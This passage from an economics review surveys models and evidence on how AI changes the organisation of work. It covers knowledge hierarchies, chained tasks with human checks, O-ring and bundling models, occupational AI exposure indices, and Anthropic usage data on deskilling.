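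A firm may need more experts when AI reduces the time they spend on each question. Suppose workers can solve 65 percent of problems and each question takes 0.7 of an expert's day. Per 100 problems, the experts spend 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 days on answers. If AI reduces the time per question to 0.5 days, the firm hires workers who can solve only 46 percent, and the experts spend 54 × 0.5 = 27 days. Expert time falls below the original 24.5 days only when each question takes less than about 0.38 days. At 0.3 days per question, it is roughly 22 days.

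This pattern is less general than Xu and colleagues suggest. The thresholds in their appendix imply that the span narrows at first under either kind of augmentation only if workers could solve more than half of all problems before AI, and under worker-level automation only if they could solve less than half. Expert-level automation always narrows the span on adoption. If a firm's workers solved 40 percent of problems, automating their tasks would narrow the span at first, but giving them an AI assistant would widen it from the start.

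The result that worker-level augmentation lowers required knowledge also depends on the model's assumptions. In another appendix, Xu and colleagues let the AI speed up work that the worker already knows how to do. If the speedup is large, the firm raises its entry requirement, because more knowledgeable workers can benefit from the speedup on more problems. In the extreme case, the firm employs only fully knowledgeable workers and needs no experts.

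### How far the assumptions hold

Both models rank everyone, including the AI, on a single scale of knowledge, so an AI at 0.6 solves exactly the problems that a person at 0.6 would solve. Actual AI systems are better than most people at some things and worse at others. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) replaces the single scale with two kinds of knowledge, one in which the AI is stronger and one in which people are. A support problem might require both knowledge of the tax rules and knowledge of how a particular customer runs its business.

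Of 100 such problems, the AI and the person could both solve 10, only the AI could solve 30, only the person could solve 20, and neither could solve 40. The AI tries every problem first and passes her the 60 it cannot solve. She solves 20 of those, a success rate of 33 percent, compared with 30 percent on unscreened problems. Her rate is higher because 30 of the 40 problems the AI solves are ones she could not. Since compute is abundant, her pay equals her success rate.

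Now suppose the AI improves where people are stronger. It learns to solve 10 of the 20 problems that only the person could solve and 24 of the 40 that neither could. It then passes 26 problems to her, she solves 10 of them, and her success rate rises to 38 percent. If it had learned only 18 of the 40, she would solve 10 of 32, or 31 percent, and her pay would fall. So AI can learn to solve half of the problems that only people could solve and still raise their pay, if it also learns to solve enough of the problems that neither could.

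That possibility disappears if the firm can fully combine the AI's partial solution with the person's. The two together could already solve the problems that the AI now learns to solve alone, so the improvement removes only work in which the person was useful, and her pay falls.

With two kinds of knowledge instead of one, the person who handles the problems the AI can't solve doesn't know everything the AI knows. She can judge the part of a solution that depends on one kind of knowledge but may have to take the other part on trust.

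The argument for assuming that all AI agents have the same knowledge is that firms can rent computing power for any system, so competition will lead them to use it for the best one. In an extension, Ide and Talamàs find that weaker systems survive only if they need much less computing power. Small, cheap models do exist, and a firm using two models at different prices could have AI as both front-line worker and expert, which the single-model assumption rules out.

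The abundance of compute mainly affects who gets the money. If AI agents were scarce relative to people, the gains from combining the two would go to the owners of the machines, not to workers. If AI agents were so plentiful that they ran out of work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would be unemployed, and only people who could solve the problems it couldn't would still have jobs. The results also require that the AI cannot solve every problem. If it could, the most knowledgeable people would lose as well.

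Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that AI makes no errors, but to do so they study a single firm and take wages as given. They therefore cannot show what happens to people the firm no longer hires. They also assume that checks catch every error, though a reviewer who has approved thirty good drafts may skim the next one. They leave this kind of complacency to future research. They expect their predictions to hold best where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in software, and less well in creative work.

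Neither model allows for learning on the job, although people in most professions acquire their knowledge by spending years on the routine problems that AI workers would take over. Both models also assume that someone solves or checks each problem separately, whereas a firm may let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last.

Neither model includes judgment calls. Each problem has a solution, and a person or machine either knows enough to find it or doesn't. Nobody in these firms chooses which problems are worth solving, and Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that their model doesn't explain where the jobs come from. A firm with an AI solver may therefore still have a human owner who decides which customers to serve and what to promise them.

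## Models of the workflow: chains of steps and bundled jobs

Most office work comes in sequences, where each step uses the result of the previous one. A firm that gives a step to AI therefore has to decide whether a person should check the result before the next step begins. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this decision in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In the parcel depot, whose ten tasks were independent, each task went to whoever did it more cheaply. When steps depend on each other, AI can be assigned a step that a person does better.

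### Steps and chains

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a step can be manual, augmented or automated. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, the AI does the work and a person checks the output, so the person does less than "augmentation" usually implies. In an automated step, the AI does the work and its output goes unchecked into another AI step. An AI chain is a run of consecutive AI steps with one human check at the end.

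Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining the business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting the report and presenting the findings. Suppose the AI does the middle three as one chain. The scientist still defines the question and presents the findings, but in between she reads only the draft report, and nobody looks at the data or the analysis separately. This arrangement is an illustration. In the model, the firm picks whichever arrangement takes the least human time.

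The time needed for an AI step depends on how often the AI gets it right. If writing the prompt and checking the answer takes t minutes, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the person needs 1/q attempts and t/q minutes on average. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. The person still checks only once per attempt at the whole chain.

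Suppose AI has success rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 on the scientist's three middle steps, and each check takes 10 minutes. Doing the steps herself, she would need 20 minutes to find the data, only 12 to build the analysis because she has built many similar ones, and 20 to draft the report.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| She does all three steps | 20 + 12 + 20 | 52 |
| AI does all three, with a check after each | 10/0.9 + 10/0.7 + 10/0.9 | 37 |
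| AI does the outer steps, she does the analysis | 10/0.9 + 12 + 10/0.9 | 34 |
| AI does all three, with one check at the end | 10/(0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9) | 18 |

Taken alone, the analysis should stay with her, because it takes her 12 minutes, while using the AI would take about 14 minutes of her time. But if she does it, she also has to check the data before she starts and the report afterwards. The chain fails 43 percent of the time but still takes about half as long as the mixed arrangement, because it needs only one check per attempt.

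The 18 minutes are based on the assumption that a report takes no longer to check when nobody has looked at the work behind it. Demirer and colleagues assume this for simplicity, and argue that chains are still worthwhile if each extra step adds less checking time than it would require on its own. In the example, the chain becomes worse than the mixed arrangement once its check takes more than about 19 minutes, since 19.4/0.567 is 34.2. Nineteen minutes isn't long for someone who has to make sure that the AI found the right data and analyzed it properly.

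The model also assumes that each attempt is independent of the last, so someone who keeps checking and retrying always gets a good result eventually. In Demirer and colleagues' example, the AI gets a middle step right only 30 percent of the time and the whole chain succeeds about one time in four, but the chain still takes the least time, at 15.6 units against 35.4. A real system that misreads a column heading on the first attempt may well misread it on the next three, and most people would fix the column themselves before then.

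### How far a chain can grow

Whether a firm gives a step to AI depends partly on where the step falls in the sequence. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI, because checking AI's work on a single step of either kind isn't worthwhile. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, the firm gives both to AI, because one check covers them. An exposure score that counts the steps AI can do would be the same for both workflows.

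Better AI can also change a workflow suddenly. In another of their examples, a hard step comes before an easy one. The firm starts using AI for the easy step when the AI gets it right half the time, and changes nothing else until the AI's success rate on that step reaches about 92%. The firm then chains the two steps, so the hard one goes to AI as well, although the AI still fails at it more than half the time.

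Automation therefore spreads from the steps AI does well to neighboring steps, as long as checking the output takes little effort, and it can spread up the hierarchy as easily as down. For the data scientist, spreading up would mean letting the AI define the question. In a one-off study of why customers leave, she can't tell from a well-written draft whether it answers the question her managers care about. She would have to meet with them to check, and automating the whole chain would no longer be worthwhile. The question behind the monthly sales report hardly varies, so the AI can do the planning too.

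Firms that minimize human time also tend to end chains where checking is quick, which may not be where mistakes do the most damage. The worker who checks the output may also know less than the one who used to do the work. In the long-run version of the model, where firms can redesign jobs and adjust pay to match, a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. A firm could then save money by hiring someone who can judge the report's prose but cannot understand the analysis.

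### Evidence that AI steps cluster

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know whether AI could do each step, whether people use AI for it, and where it comes in the sequence. The first of their two samples covers 872 occupations in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do. Human raters in an earlier exposure study had judged which O\*NET tasks AI could speed up, and Anthropic had published data on which ones people use its chatbot Claude for. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so the team had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, sequence them.

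The other sample covers 525 groups of business activities, such as procurement, from a catalog in which working groups of practitioners list the steps in the order they perform them. The order is more reliable in this sample, but the AI labels are less reliable because the team had to take them from similarly worded O\*NET tasks. Only 15 percent of the steps had a close enough match, and the team counted the rest as done without AI.

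| Prediction | Occupations, ordered by GPT-5-mini | Business processes, ordered by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random orders |
| AI is likelier to do a step if it does the one before or after | 4 to 6 percentage points likelier for each such neighbor | Too few comparable steps to test |
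| Firms use less AI where the steps it could do are scattered | No detectable effect | Use falls by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scatter |

For the neighbor test, the team compared similar tasks in different occupations. Without controls for the type of occupation or activity, the difference was about 11 points, so around half of it reflected some kinds of work using more AI throughout. With these controls, AI use two steps away made no difference. This fits an average run of 1.45 steps, which means most runs are one step long.

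The evidence that AI use is lower in jobs with scattered steps is weaker than it once appeared. Demirer and colleagues listed this pattern among their findings in a June 2026 summary, but in the October version they find it only in the business processes. The size of the effect also depends on how closely a step must match an O\*NET task to receive its label. As the team varied this cutoff, the estimate stayed negative but ranged from −0.11 to −0.63.

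The occupation results depend heavily on the order that the language model produced. Demirer and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 345 business processes whose order they knew. It put about 70 percent of adjacent pairs in the right order, against 50 percent for guessing, and reproduced the whole sequence for 24 percent of processes. On records of actual cases from organizations such as a police force and a hospital, it got 68 percent of adjacent pairs right. In one of these, it put "Request Payment" first, as if an employee were asking for money, but this was the finance system's second-to-last step.

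The run and neighbor tests depend on adjacent pairs of tasks. Random mistakes in the ordering would mostly hide a real pattern, but a language model might also place tasks on similar topics side by side. Because AI use tends to cluster by topic, this could create a pattern that isn't in the work. Eleven prompts gave much the same results, but they all went to the same model, so they don't rule this out. The business processes avoid this problem because practitioners ordered them, and their AI steps still come in longer runs than chance would produce, although the difference is small.

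The data also can't show whether anyone checked the work between steps. A public relations specialist who uses Claude for three tasks in a row and reads every answer looks the same in these records as one who reads only the last. So the tests support the idea that AI use clusters, but it remains an assumption that the middle steps go unchecked.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), tasks depend on each other in another way, because their qualities multiply. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which one badly done task ruins an otherwise good product. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker has more time for the others.

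The simplest version, which aleximas works through algebraically, makes the quality of a task proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose a lawyer spends two hours on each of four tasks: reviewing documents, talking with the client, choosing a strategy and drafting. Each task has a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, which is also 1. Software then takes over the document review at the same quality. The lawyer can now spend two hours and forty minutes on each remaining task, so the quality of each rises to 1.33 and output rises to 1.33³, or about 2.4. Output would be no lower than before even if the software reviewed documents only about 42 percent as well as the lawyer.

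Gans and Goldfarb draw three conclusions. Automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so adding up the effects task by task gives the wrong answer. Firms may need to adopt several tools together, even if the technology improves smoothly. Pay can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the remaining human tasks then limit the value of the whole job.

The gain in the lawyer example is so large because quality rises in proportion to time, without limit. An extra forty minutes with a client is useful, but it probably doesn't raise quality by a third. The gain also depends on the lawyer spending the freed time on the remaining tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer putting together the evidence on a patient.

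There is evidence that radiologists don't always use AI this way. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context*, radiologists with AI predictions paid less attention to the patient's clinical history, and their assessments stayed closer to the prediction. Some shift is reasonable, because the AI makes the image more informative, but the drop in attention was about 2.6 times what that would justify. The drop appeared in all but the most skilled groups. The AI advised on the image but didn't take over the reading, so this isn't a direct test of the O-ring model, but it is evidence against the idea that people will turn to the part of the work that AI can't do.

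Remaining tasks protect a worker only until the last one is automated. aleximas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs the worker, but if this is the last one, the firm saves the whole wage. Jobs made of a few core tasks are therefore the most attractive to automate, and aleximas worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are higher. A reader of the post adds that someone in an O-ring job might become increasingly valuable until the last task is automated, and then lose the job almost overnight.

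### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask what is lost when a task is taken out of a job. In their model a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person does the other. In a weak bundle, little is lost by separating the tasks. AI takes over one, the person's job shrinks to the other, and workers start to lose out once lower prices no longer increase sales much. In a strong bundle, the same person has to do both tasks, so AI improves the work without replacing the person.

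*The task is not the job*, in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, contrasts bookkeeping clerks with accountants. A clerk records transactions and reconciles ledgers, and software can do either task separately. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and carries the legal risk. The US government projects that clerks' jobs will fall by 6 percent over the decade to 2034 and accountants' jobs will grow by 5 percent. These are forecasts, so they show only that the government's economists also expect the two occupations to fare differently.

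Several things can hold a bundle together, including unpredictable demand. A customer-service call about a bug may look routine but turn out not to be, and a firm can't split the call between a person and a machine if it can't tell in advance what the caller needs. In a July 2026 talk, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano also mentioned actions that must be synchronized, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that employers can measure only jointly.

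Radiology is his main example of a strong bundle. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty is now among the best paid in medicine and is hiring in record numbers. The proposed explanation is that radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. This is plausible, but growing demand for scans, or scan-reading software that still can't work alone, would produce the same hiring figures. The strength of a bundle is hard to observe directly, and inferring it from the job's survival makes the explanation circular.

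Routine customer support is a weaker bundle of tasks. According to Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, AI at first makes a junior agent more effective by giving her what senior agents know. Once it passes what Garicano calls the autonomy threshold, it can answer customers without her. The threshold is higher for messier jobs. Some experiments find that novices gain most from AI advice, which fits Ide and Talamàs's advice-only case, but these results may therefore describe a temporary stage.

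In the talk, Garicano argued that unbundling threatens workers more than automation does. If it becomes cheaper to coordinate separate workers and machines, AI can take the tasks it does well out of many jobs, leaving only narrower jobs that more people can do and that pay less.

### Who gets the tasks that are left

When AI takes over part of a job, a firm can spread the remaining work across existing jobs, add it to a broader job, or create a specialist job for it. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a job's cost is the total skill it requires multiplied by its total hours, including the time spent handing work to the next person. Combining tasks into one job removes a hand-off, but the firm then pays for all the worker's skills during every hour of the job.

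The three tasks in their example require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take one, two and two hours. A handover takes three hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. The first row below is their example, and the others are calculated with the same formula after AI changes one task.

| Situation | Cost of three separate jobs | Cost if one worker does tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18.5 | 18 |
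| AI does task 1, leaving a check that needs a skill of 1 | 10.5 | 11 |
| AI halves the time for task 2 | 17.5 | 14 |

In the second row, the firm splits the job because the person who hands over the work now costs little to employ. In the third, the broader job becomes clearly better because the firm pays for unused skills for less time. Demirer and colleagues therefore decline to predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

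Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also ranks tasks by the expertise they require. A job's pay depends on its most expert task, so a firm wastes money when a highly paid person does simple work. But a worker who takes over someone else's work has to reconstruct what has already happened. In this model, automation splits a job if standard connections let anyone pass work to the machine and take it back. It can widen a mid-level job if running the machine requires knowing the case.

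Gans also finds that protecting a bundle can save the top job but eliminate the one below it. Suppose a paralegal used to assemble the closing documents for a merger, and software now does this, but only for someone who knows the deal. The lawyer keeps their job and runs the software between other tasks. The paralegal's position disappears, even though people wouldn't call the lawyer's new duty a paralegal's job.

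### Where the models disagree about what stays human

The two models differ most clearly on the data scientist's analysis step. AI gets it right 70 percent of the time, and she does it faster. In the chain model, the AI does the step. In the O-ring model, she has a strong reason to do it herself, because a bad analysis ruins the job even when the data and the report are good. If she makes no mistakes in the analysis and nobody checks any of the steps, the whole job comes out right 81 percent of the time when she does the analysis and 57 percent of the time when the AI does.

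The models differ here because the final check catches a bad result in the chain model, while in the O-ring model the bad result stays in the product. A failure in the chain model therefore wastes ten minutes and requires another attempt. Which model applies to a real step depends on whether the person at the end could spot the error. If the analysis double-counts customers, the totals in the report may not add up, and the scientist will see it. But the report will look fine if the analysis counts anyone who hasn't ordered for three months as a lost customer, even though six months might have been equally defensible and would have led to a different conclusion. A judgment call like this produces no failed attempt to reject, so the success rate that the chain model needs has no clear meaning.

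In the bundle models, people keep tasks for other reasons. In a strong bundle, a radiologist may keep reading scans that AI reads equally well, because she has to know them to advise the surgeon. Garicano's talk also covered jobs that rest on authority. He thinks AI can't replace people in these jobs because staff confide in those they trust, somebody has to be liable, and people who can't judge an outcome judge the procedure instead. On this view, people keep making the decisions near the top of an organization even if AI would decide well.

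Gans's ranking by expertise also favors the top, which suggests something close to bottom-up automation, with junior roles going first. aleximas's argument depends on the number of tasks in a job, not their level, so a hotel receptionist who does fifteen different things is safer than a well-paid specialist who does one. In *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, Noahpinion doubts that any fixed set of tasks outside the strong bundles will stay human, since AI's strengths and weaknesses keep changing, and expects firms to hire generalists who do whatever AI does badly that year.

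## Exposure studies: which tasks and occupations AI can reach

Economic models of the firm assume that AI can do certain tasks. Exposure studies estimate which ones across all occupations. The studies published in 2026 put much office work within AI's reach and most manual work outside it. They are much less informative about whether AI takes over the planning or the execution of that office work.

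### How researchers build a score

Researchers usually start from O\*NET, whose 2026 edition lists 18,796 tasks across 923 US occupations. They label each task by how much AI could speed it up, turn the labels into numbers, and average them for each occupation.

The most widely used exposure labels come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose chatbot would be enough, 0.5 if the chatbot would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if AI couldn't save that much time.

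Suppose a travel agent does only four of the tasks that O\*NET lists for the job. The time shares and labels here are invented.

| Task | Share of time | What halving the time would need | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and selling tours | 40% | A chatbot | 1 | 0.40 |
| Computing the cost of a trip | 20% | A chatbot linked to live fares | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Requesting tickets | 20% | A chatbot linked to the booking system | 0.5 | 0.10 |
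| Collecting payment | 20% | Not possible | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole job** | 100% | | | **0.60** |

The half credit for tasks that need extra software is a convention. The agent would score 0.40 with no credit and 0.80 with full credit. Using the 2023 labels, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 5.5 million US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Evidence about AI can't settle which number is right, because the choice depends on how much a tool that nobody has built yet should count today.

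The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by whether O\*NET classes them as core or supplemental, while Mouchel and colleagues weight them by working time, estimated from worker surveys. If the agent's four tasks counted equally, the score would be 0.50 instead of 0.60, and the job would no longer be above the threshold.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites the best-known result of the 2023 study, that roughly 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models. It also cites a replication by Michelle Yin and colleagues, who had three newer models apply the same scheme. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model.

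### What later indices changed

Some researchers have tried to make the ratings less arbitrary. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) asked models to label tasks from their descriptions alone. More than 20 percent of the labels changed when they varied only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When the models could consult news reports and research abstracts about what AI had done, fewer than 2 percent of the labels changed with temperature.

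For the index they released in November 2026, Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate every task with this kind of evidence, assuming a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in office software. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 in the 2023 scores to 0.86, and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. The models gave more weight than before to document work and less to anything that has to happen live. The new scores are more stable, but no outside experts have checked the labels, and the evidence comes mostly from English-language business and technology news, which covers offices better than building sites.

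Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked what developers could train AI to do, rather than what it can speed up now. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times and receives a reward when the result is good. Training is therefore easier if a computer can simulate the task with little computing power and check the result quickly. AI models scored each task from 1 to 10 on eight such features, and the average was converted to an index from 0 to 100. The 44 percent of tasks that need a body scored zero. Two other models produced almost the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97.

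*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate a worker who breaks a task into steps and estimates how many minutes a chatbot would save on each. By this measure, 47 percent of occupations could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of their tasks, compared with 69 percent when tasks are rated directly against a list of AI's capabilities. The simulated workers often ran into obstacles that such a rating leaves out, such as private data or company systems that the chatbot couldn't open. The simulation covers chatbots but not agents, so it probably understates what AI could do by late 2026.

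### Pay, preparation and seniority

These three indices rank workers in different ways and use different scales, so only the shapes are comparable.

| Index | Workers ranked by | Bottom | Peak | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning index (0–100) | Pay, in tenths | 34.2 | 42.7, in the eighth tenth | 39.0 |
| Reinforcement-learning index (0–100) | Seniority | 37.0, entry level | 42.9, mid-level | 34.2, executives |
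| November open index (0–1) | Pay, in fifths | 0.13 | 0.49, in the top fifth | 0.49 |
| Simulation-based measure | Education, experience and training needed | Low, under a year | The second-highest level | The same or lower, four years or more |

All three studies show more exposure in the upper middle of the labor market than at the bottom, but they differ at the top. In the open index, exposure keeps rising with pay. In the simulation, it levels off or falls among the occupations that need the most preparation. In the reinforcement-learning index, it falls among the best-paid and most senior occupations.

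The disagreement over pay is smaller than it looks. The top fifth in the open index combines the two highest deciles, which would hide a small dip at the very top. The reinforcement-learning index falls by less than four points out of 100 between the eighth decile and the highest. After accounting for seniority, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink find no clear link between their index and an occupation's average pay.

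The seniority result is firmer, but it doesn't compare junior and senior people in the same job. Every position gets the score of its occupation, so a trainee accountant and a senior accountant score the same. The peak at mid-level therefore shows that trainable occupations employ many mid-level people, not that AI could learn a mid-level accountant's tasks more easily than a trainee's.

Physical work explains most of the lowest scores. Dishwashers, cleaners and stonemasons score zero on the reinforcement-learning index because software cannot do manual work. Across all tasks, that index has a correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 scores. Among tasks that a computer could do, the correlation falls to 0.38, and it is slightly negative when the 2023 scores come from human raters. So the indices agree mainly on which jobs require physical work, and much less on desk work, where the question of who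 plans and who executes arises.

### Taking tasks out of a job

Averages by occupation can't show which parts of a job AI reaches. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Anthropic economists Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) therefore matched Claude conversations from November 2025 to individual O\*NET tasks. O\*NET doesn't record how much schooling a task requires, so they trained a model to predict it from the task's wording, using the typical education of people in the occupation as a guide. The predicted schooling averaged 14.4 years for tasks people brought to Claude and 13.2 years for all tasks in the economy.

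They then removed the tasks that Claude covers from each job. A job is deskilled if the remaining tasks require less skill than the original mix, and upskilled if they require more.

| Occupation | Tasks that Claude covers | Tasks left for the person | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Deciding which material needs revising (18.7 years); recommending changes in scope or format (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6); observing production and experiments (13.5) | Deskilling |
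| Travel agents | Planning and selling tours (13.5); computing costs (13.4) | Requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) | Deskilling |
| Several kinds of teachers | Grading, advising students, writing grants, doing research | Lecturing in person, managing a classroom | Deskilling |
| Real estate managers | Keeping sales records (12.8); comparing rents with the market (12.6) | Securing loans, negotiating with architects, meeting boards | Upskilling |

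For the four travel-agent tasks in the table, the simple average of required schooling falls from 12.6 years to about 11.8. Across the economy the net effect is deskilling, because Claude covers the tasks that need more schooling.

Technical writers are the clearest example of top-down automation in the list. The chatbot determines what needs revising, while a person watches the production line and draws the diagrams. Real estate managers are close to the opposite, since the chatbot keeps the records while a person negotiates. Both examples come from the same month of data on the same chatbot.

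Appel and colleagues also use a framework by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson to consider what might happen to pay. If a job loses its expert tasks, more people can do it, so wages fall and employment grows. If it loses its simple tasks, fewer people qualify, so wages rise and employment shrinks. By this reasoning, travel agents would grow in number and earn less, while real estate managers would shrink in number and earn more. In its summary, Anthropic (2026) cautions that it isn't necessarily predicting deskilling, because the labor market could adjust in ways the exercise leaves out.

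The exercise also assumes that a task leaves the job once Claude can help with it. In the same data, 52 percent of conversations were augmentation, in which the user learned, asked for feedback or worked through several drafts, and 45 percent were automation. A travel agent who rewrites an itinerary with Claude's help is still planning. Claude also failed at many tasks, succeeding at 66 percent of college-level tasks and 70 percent of those that require less than a high school education.

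Counting tasks can also make it hard to see which part of a job matters. Claude covers only two of the nine tasks O\*NET lists for data entry workers, but one of them, reading and entering data, takes up most of their day. Claude also does well on radiologists' two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and writing reports, which are the most expert part of their work. Their hands-on and administrative tasks remain, so radiologists appear barely affected when measured by task count.

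### What the March and June reports added

Anthropic published two more reports in 2026, and neither included a new removal exercise among its main findings. In March, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks was still about 49 percent. The average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90, and the average schooling needed to understand their prompts fell from 12.2 years to 11.9.

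This does not mean that AI had started taking lower-level work. More people were asking about sports results and the weather, and some coding had moved from the chatbot to the company's tools for developers. The prompt figure also can't be compared with the 14.4 years of schooling for a task, because it measures how hard a message is to read.

For the June report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked what share of their tasks AI could already do alone. People with at least 15 years of experience gave answers about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, they most often mentioned judgment, context and reading a situation. This supports the bottom-up claim, but the survey measures beliefs, and experienced workers have an interest in thinking their experience is hard to copy.

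The June report also weakens the assumption behind the removal exercise. Claude wrote longer replies in conversations about the work of better-paid occupations, but users also took about one and a half times as many turns as in conversations about the lowest-paid work. If Claude were simply taking those tasks away, we would expect people to do less as Claude did more.

### Why a score is weak evidence about levels of work

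Observed AI use lags well behind exposure. Wan and colleagues found 7,159 tasks on which a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time, but people hardly used Claude for 79 percent of them. Some of the gap is probably slow adoption, and some of it is work that people do with other companies' products. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also point out that someone has to pay to build a training environment, so developers will build one only for tasks that many people perform, and they have less reason to if those people earn little. Clerks could therefore keep doing a task for years even if it has a very high exposure score.

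The larger problem is that the scores measure time, and decisions often take little of it. The November index labels a task by the step that takes up most of its time. Suppose a lawyer spends a day collecting precedents for a liability cap and ten minutes choosing the number. The label depends on the collecting, so it would be the same whoever chose the number. The instructions to the raters even list outlining a negotiation strategy and building a decision matrix as work that a chatbot can speed up, though both are preparation for a decision that the person may still make.

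O\*NET's tasks are also too broad to separate levels of work. One task for computer programmers covers writing, analyzing, reviewing and rewriting programs. When Wan and colleagues simulated a programmer doing it, the steps included agreeing with a product manager on what counted as finished, designing the workflow, and outlining the core of the algorithm. The simulated programmer expected AI to save a third of the time on the agreement and more than half on the algorithm. That looks like bottom-up automation inside a single task, though these figures are guesses generated by a language model. Most exposure scores average over steps like these, so they can't show such differences.

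Accountability is even harder to find in the task list. Some occupations have tasks such as approving or signing documents, but O\*NET rarely lists answering for a result, or deciding what the work is for, as a task. Mouchel and colleagues partly compensate by showing the raters a survey answer about how much responsibility the occupation carries for other people's health and safety. Every task in the occupation gets the same answer, so the index can't show which tasks someone is liable for.

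Years of schooling are a poor measure of a task's level in the hierarchy. The education model estimates that planning and selling a tour takes 13.5 years of schooling and adding up its costs takes 13.4, although the first task sets the plan and the second carries it out. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, but the model assigns 17.7 years to one of their tasks, searching databases for relevant laws, because the description resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals. The task is still execution, since someone else chooses the legal argument that the search supports. Appel and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error. Connecting wires to circuit breakers needs little formal schooling, but Autor and Thompson's framework would class it as expert work. So the gap between 14.4 and 13.2 years shows that Claude's users bring it the kind of work that graduates do, but not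 whether that work consists of setting goals or following them.

Claude's users also differ from the workforce as a whole. Computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of the chatbot's conversations, while the occupations that do them employ about 4 percent of American workers. In the June survey, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but only 4 percent of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude for things other than managing. The data therefore contain little of the work in which people set goals for others, so they can show little about whether AI is taking over the top of task hierarchies.

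Data from one company can distort an exposure index. Mouchel and colleagues released their index in two versions, one adjusted to match Claude use. The best-paid fifth of workers are 3.9 times as exposed as the lowest-paid fifth in the unadjusted version and 4.9 times as exposed in the adjusted one. The researchers recommend the unadjusted version for describing what AI can do. The usage measure also depends on the older scores, because Anthropic counts a task as used only if the 2023 study had already rated it as exposed.

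### What the scores suggest about direction

It is fairly clear that AI software doesn't start with the lowest-paid occupations, because they involve so much physical work. That pattern would change if robots became cheap and capable. We also can't infer anything about planning from it, since dishwashers and stonemasons both make decisions that no index measures.

The reinforcement-learning index offers the best hint about which levels of work AI can reach, because its features include how easily someone can check a result. Data entry workers, proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks top its list, all of whom follow rules set by others. Chief executives score high on the 2023 measures but low on this index, since nobody can quickly tell whether a strategy was good. Both results support the bottom-up claim, for the reason its supporters give.

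The same index also ranks air traffic controllers, power dispatchers and railroad yardmasters much higher than the 2023 scores do. These people direct other people's work or decide where trains and electricity should go, and instruments show within minutes whether they decided well. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink write that these jobs face a clear automation risk that older indices miss. If they are right, AI can be trained to plan as readily as to do clerical work when the results are quick and measurable, and it could start allocating people's work well before it can set a company's strategy.

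## Junior and senior employment since 2022

If AI takes over execution first, and the newest employees do most of it, jobs for beginners should disappear before jobs for experienced staff. In the United States, young workers have fallen behind in occupations with high AI exposure scores. Economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI.

### What payroll records show

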